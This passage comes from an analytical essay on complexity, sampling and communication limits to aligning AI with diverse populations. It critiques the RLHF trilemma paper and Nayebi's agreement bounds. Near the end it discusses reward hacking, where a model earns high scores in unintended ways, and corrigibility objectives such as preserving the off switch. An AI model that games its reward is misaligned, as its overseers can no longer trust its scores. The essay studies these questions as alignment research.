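In another paper from 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that complexity could help election organisers. If finding a successful misreport is NP-hard, voters might be unable to cheat even though cheating is possible in principle. Their paper described a variant of the Copeland rule for which this problem is NP-hard, and in 1991 Bartholdi and Orlin proved the same for instant runoff.

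Computational difficulty gives little protection against strategic voting. For the Borda and ordinary Copeland rules, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave a fast method for a single voter who wants a favourite to win. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each following place with any rival that can go there without overtaking the favourite. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that under Kemeny's rule, a group that wants a particular ranking to win can do no better than submit that ranking.

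Even where manipulation is NP-hard, typical cases tend to be easy. Toby Walsh tested instant runoff on millions of elections and reported in 2010 that a computer could nearly always quickly find a misreport that would help a single voter, or prove that none existed. Mossel and Rácz proved in 2012 that opportunities to manipulate are not rare when rankings are uniformly random, unless the rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate, such as a dictatorship. Real rankings aren't uniformly random, so Walsh's experiments are probably the better guide to practice.

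Annotators' limited information may protect feedback data better than the computational difficulty of manipulating it. A strategic annotator has to guess how others will answer, because most annotators see only a few pairs and none of their colleagues' labels. This protection is weaker against an organised group whose members share their plans, since they have less need to guess.

### Sorting the limits by remedy

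A developer who collects utilities still has to decide how to compare one person's scale with another's, and whether a more equal distribution of utility is worth a lower average. A faster computer can compute the exact Kemeny ranking, but that helps only a developer who has already chosen Kemeny's rule.

| Limit | With unlimited computing power | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Kemeny rankings, proportional lists and calibrated groups are hard to find | Disappears | More computation |
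| A claimed Kemeny ranking is hard to check | Disappears | More computation |
| Equal shares can hide unequal average welfare | Remains | Richer feedback, such as strength of preference or group membership |
| One comparison per annotator can't show how evenly benefits are spread | Remains | Richer feedback, such as a second comparison by the same person |
| Arrow's conditions contradict one another | Remains | A choice of which condition to give up |
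| With five or more candidates and an even number of annotators, no deterministic rule treats annotators equally, satisfies Pareto optimality and is strategyproof | Remains | A choice between tolerating some manipulation and drawing lots |
| Some rules are safe only because misreports are hard to compute | Gets worse | Richer feedback doesn't help; choose a rule that is safe for other reasons |

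## Do general complexity bounds show that faithful alignment is out of reach?

The limits described so far apply to particular rules, loss functions and kinds of feedback, so a developer can sometimes avoid a limit by switching to a different one of these. Two recent papers make the broader claim that faithful alignment with a large, varied population takes too many resources whatever method the developer uses. One mainly counts computing steps and samples, and the other counts the bits that people and AI systems have to exchange. Neither shows that alignment is out of reach. The resources needed become prohibitive mainly when there are enormously many situations or values, and knowing what people want in one tells the developer nothing about the others.

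### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once. They define the three properties as follows:

- A policy is *ε-representative* if the estimate of its value from the learned reward model is within ε of the average value that the population assigns to it.
- A training procedure is *tractable* if the samples and computing steps it needs grow at most polynomially.
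- A policy is *δ-robust* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average value stays above a chosen minimum under a random disturbance, such as poisoned training data or an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

Their main claim is that a policy with small ε and δ requires at least on the order of

κ × 2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

operations, where d is the "context dimension" and n appears to be the size of the population. The paper states this result informally, without a proof, and defines neither d nor κ. One of its examples mentions 2^100 possible contexts, which suggests that d counts the yes-or-no features of a context, such as whether the user is a child or whether the question is medical.

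Robustness is defined in terms of a random disturbance, which is much easier to test than the worst-case disturbance used in the argument for the exponential bound. That argument starts from an ideal policy, the one with the highest average value under the worst possible disturbance. If every combination of d features can have its own effect, finding the worst case means checking all 2^d combinations, or about 10^15 for 50 features.

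Rough calculations, which are not in the paper, show how much this matters. If people rate a policy from 0 to 1, a poll of 38,000 random people gives the population's average to within 0.01 with 99.9% probability, whether the population is a city or the whole world. If a policy passes 3,000 random disturbances without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. But the poll needs ratings on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. "Representative" is also a weak condition here. It requires only that the developer know the average, so a policy that suits 90% of people and fails the rest can meet it.

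These tests only check a finished policy. Finding a good one could still take exponentially many questions if knowing what people want in one context doesn't help predict what they want in any other. Even then, the trilemma fails if the chosen minimum is so low that a policy can meet it while ignoring the context.

The formula gives odd results. With κ = 1, 50 features, a million people, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, it comes to about 10^16 operations, the bottom of the range that Sahoo and colleagues give. A single modern AI chip can do that in well under a minute. Raising the population to eight billion divides the bound by 8,000, because n is in the denominator, although the paper argues that larger populations are harder to represent. The top of the range, 10^51 operations, would be out of reach, but it requires about 166 features. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the number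 of features, d, which the paper leaves undefined.

The sample sizes are similarly uncertain. Sahoo and colleagues write that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples today and would need 10 million to 100 million for global representation, but they don't derive the second range. The first range is too low for at least some developers, since Meta reported more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Sahoo and colleagues also claim that the number of reward models has to grow with the square root of the population, which would mean about 90,000 for the whole world. Halpern and colleagues proved that 25 are enough to match the share of any population that prefers one response to another, with a calibration error of 0.01. The two groups may mean different things by diversity, but only Halpern and colleagues define what they mean.

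The paper makes a stronger point about who the annotators are. Developers often recruit similar people because such people agree more with each other, and then give more weight to those who agree. Even a hundred million comparisons from such a group would misrepresent everyone else, while a much smaller random sample would not.

### What shared structure changes

Suppose the value of a response is a starting value plus a fixed adjustment for each of 50 features. Then 51 numbers describe people's wishes in all 10^15 contexts, and the developer can estimate them from a moderate number of ratings. Finding the worst context is also easy, because the developer can set each feature separately to its less favourable value.

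Now suppose that pairs of features interact, so that a blunt answer is fine for an expert and fine on a trivial topic but has an extra effect when both are true. There are 1,225 pairs, so 1,276 numbers describe everything, still few enough to learn. But finding the worst context becomes NP-hard as the number of features grows, because this task can encode Max Cut, the problem behind Peters's three-voter proof, with each feature as a point and its two values as the two sides. Shared structure removes the need for exponentially many samples but leaves an ordinary NP-hard problem, which solvers can often handle at this size.

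The example also shows when the 2^d bound could be unconditional. If a computer can quickly calculate a policy's value in any given context, then the question of whether the policy fails in some context is in NP. A proof that answering it takes exponential time would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. An unconditional bound is possible only if the developer has to learn the values by asking, and each context needs its own questions.

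Sahoo and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in specific settings. They call for structured methods that would replace 2^d with a polynomial such as d^k. Until then, they recommend that developers choose one of three compromises and disclose which: represent a core of perhaps 30 values, defend against about a hundred realistic disturbances, or commit the full resources where the stakes justify it. They also warn that companies might use the trilemma to excuse biased systems, and write that current systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits".

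### The cost of reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a model of alignment and a bound that holds regardless of computing power. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents have different information about the state and may also start from different beliefs, or *priors*. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

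The agents are honest and perfectly rational and can compute anything instantly. Nayebi's reasoning is that if agreement is costly even for them, it will be at least as costly for real people and machines. The main theorem states that in some cases, any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

For two agents and one objective, a counting argument gives the bound. Suppose the first agent knows the value, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the second has no idea. A conversation of k bits can go in at most 2^k ways, and each leaves the second agent with one estimate. That estimate is close enough only if the true value lies within ε on either side, a range of length 2ε. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the ranges together have to cover that share of the possibilities, so

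k ≥ log₂((1 − δ) / (2ε)).

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an extended version, adds up this amount over all pairs of agents and all objectives. With 100 agents, five objectives, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each of the 4,950 pairs needs at least 5.6 bits per objective. The total is about 138,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes, which is less than the size of a small photograph.

The total number of bits becomes enormous only if M, the number of objectives, does. Nayebi's worst case has a separate objective for each state of the world. If 50 yes-or-no features described each state, that would be about 10^15 objectives and 3 × 10^19 bits. The conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore assumes that people have an exponential number of values, and that agreeing on some of them doesn't help with the rest.

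### Do the pairs really add up?

The N² in the bound is doubtful, because one message can help many pairs agree. In an example that is not in either version of the paper, each of 100 agents has a private number between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of these numbers. Ninety-nine agents send their numbers to the hundredth, rounded to 8 bits, and that agent sends back the average, also rounded to 8 bits. Everyone then knows the true average to within 0.004, so no two agents' expectations differ by more than 0.008. This takes 1,584 bits per objective, or 7,920 for five, compared with the 138,000 that adding up the pairs would require.

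This example shows that adding up the pairs is not enough to prove the theorem. It doesn't refute the theorem, which requires only that some hard cases exist. For agents with a common prior, quadratic growth cannot continue as the group gets larger. A 2005 theorem by Aaronson, which Nayebi uses elsewhere in the paper, implies that agents who communicate through a hub can agree after a number of messages proportional to N, for any fixed ε and δ.

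The dependence on M is more of a practical concern, because people take time to answer questions even when computers can process the resulting bits quickly. If each of the 8 bits is a yes-or-no answer that takes a person 30 seconds, five objectives take 20 minutes of each person's time. Five thousand unrelated objectives would take about 333 hours.

Nayebi's model also differs from the problem of combining judgments. Its agents all have the same objectives and differ only in what they believe about the world, while the nine annotators who ranked the essay responses might know all the same facts and still want different things. A developer doesn't need annotators to agree with one another, because each can send in a ranking. A ranking of twenty responses takes about 61 bits, so 100 annotators send about 6,100 bits in total, and Kemeny's rule needs no further information from them. Lower bounds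 on the communication needed to reach consensus therefore don't apply to aggregation.

### Rare events and limited agents

Two further results concern D, the number of possible states for each objective. One covers agents who first work out a common prior through a particular set of equations and whose beliefs shift only a limited amount with each bit. For these agents, the bound has an added term, D × ν, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. With 20 yes-or-no features and ν = 0.1, this term is about 105,000 bits per pair and objective, up to a constant factor, compared with 5.6 from the general bound. Agents who communicate in other ways may avoid this term.

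The other result drops the assumption of unlimited computing power and covers agents who learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling. If two agents disagree only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they need roughly a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways people didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible states. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that random sampling misses rare events. It doesn't model training, and a tester who knows where to look can examine a rare event directly.

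Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need about 10^(10^13) operations to agree on one objective, even with a common prior and with ε = δ = ½. This is an upper bound for one protocol, which also has to make the agents nearly indistinguishable from ideal reasoners. For the same ε and δ, the general lower bound for a pair is log₂(½) = −1, so it doesn't require them to exchange any bits. The 10^(10^13) figure shows how slow that protocol could be, but other protocols may be far faster.

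### Nayebi's advice and a reader's objection

Nayebi recommends keeping the set of objectives small, choosing ones that people can agree on, and focusing tests on the situations where failure would be most dangerous. None of these recommendations depends on the N² term. In a blog post about the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi calls the number of values a more fundamental obstacle than the number of agents, partly because AI systems don't have to agree with each other as long as they agree with people. A coding assistant, for instance, may need only a few values.

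For systems with broader uses, the post proposes *corrigibility*, which roughly means that a system accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi splits this into four safety objectives, which come before the task itself in a strict order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving the off switch, being truthful and limiting side effects on the world.

A reader of the post replied that the practical question is when developers can make D small. The reader also doubted that a strict order of objectives would work, because an agent that can't be certain how its actions affect the first objective might spend all its effort on that one and never reach the others. Nayebi answered that the safety objectives are tests of a single step, such as whether the agent waited for approval, so only the task objective depends on long-term predictions. The reader accepted this for the formal model but said the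 challenge is to build a real AI system that treats the objectives this way. Nothing in this exchange affects the communication bound.

### Steps, samples and bits

NP-hardness concerns how many computing steps a problem takes. Sample bounds limit what a developer can learn from the people it has asked, and communication bounds set the minimum that agents must tell each other to agree.

Allowing ten times the error in a poll cuts the number of people needed by a factor of 100. In Nayebi's bound, the same change saves only 3.3 bits per pair and objective, so loosening the standard of agreement hardly helps if there are too many objectives.

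| Bound | What it counts | Would P = NP remove it? | Does approximation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny ranking | Computing steps | Yes | Yes, with complete data: polynomial time for any fixed ratio above 1 |
| Poll of a population's average | Samples | No | Yes, the number of samples falls with the square of the error |
| Trilemma, if a known formula gives the values | Computing steps | Yes | Depends on the formula |
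| Trilemma, if every context is unrelated | Questions to people | No | It makes checking a policy easy, but not finding a good one |
| Nayebi's agreement bound | Bits exchanged | No | Only slightly |
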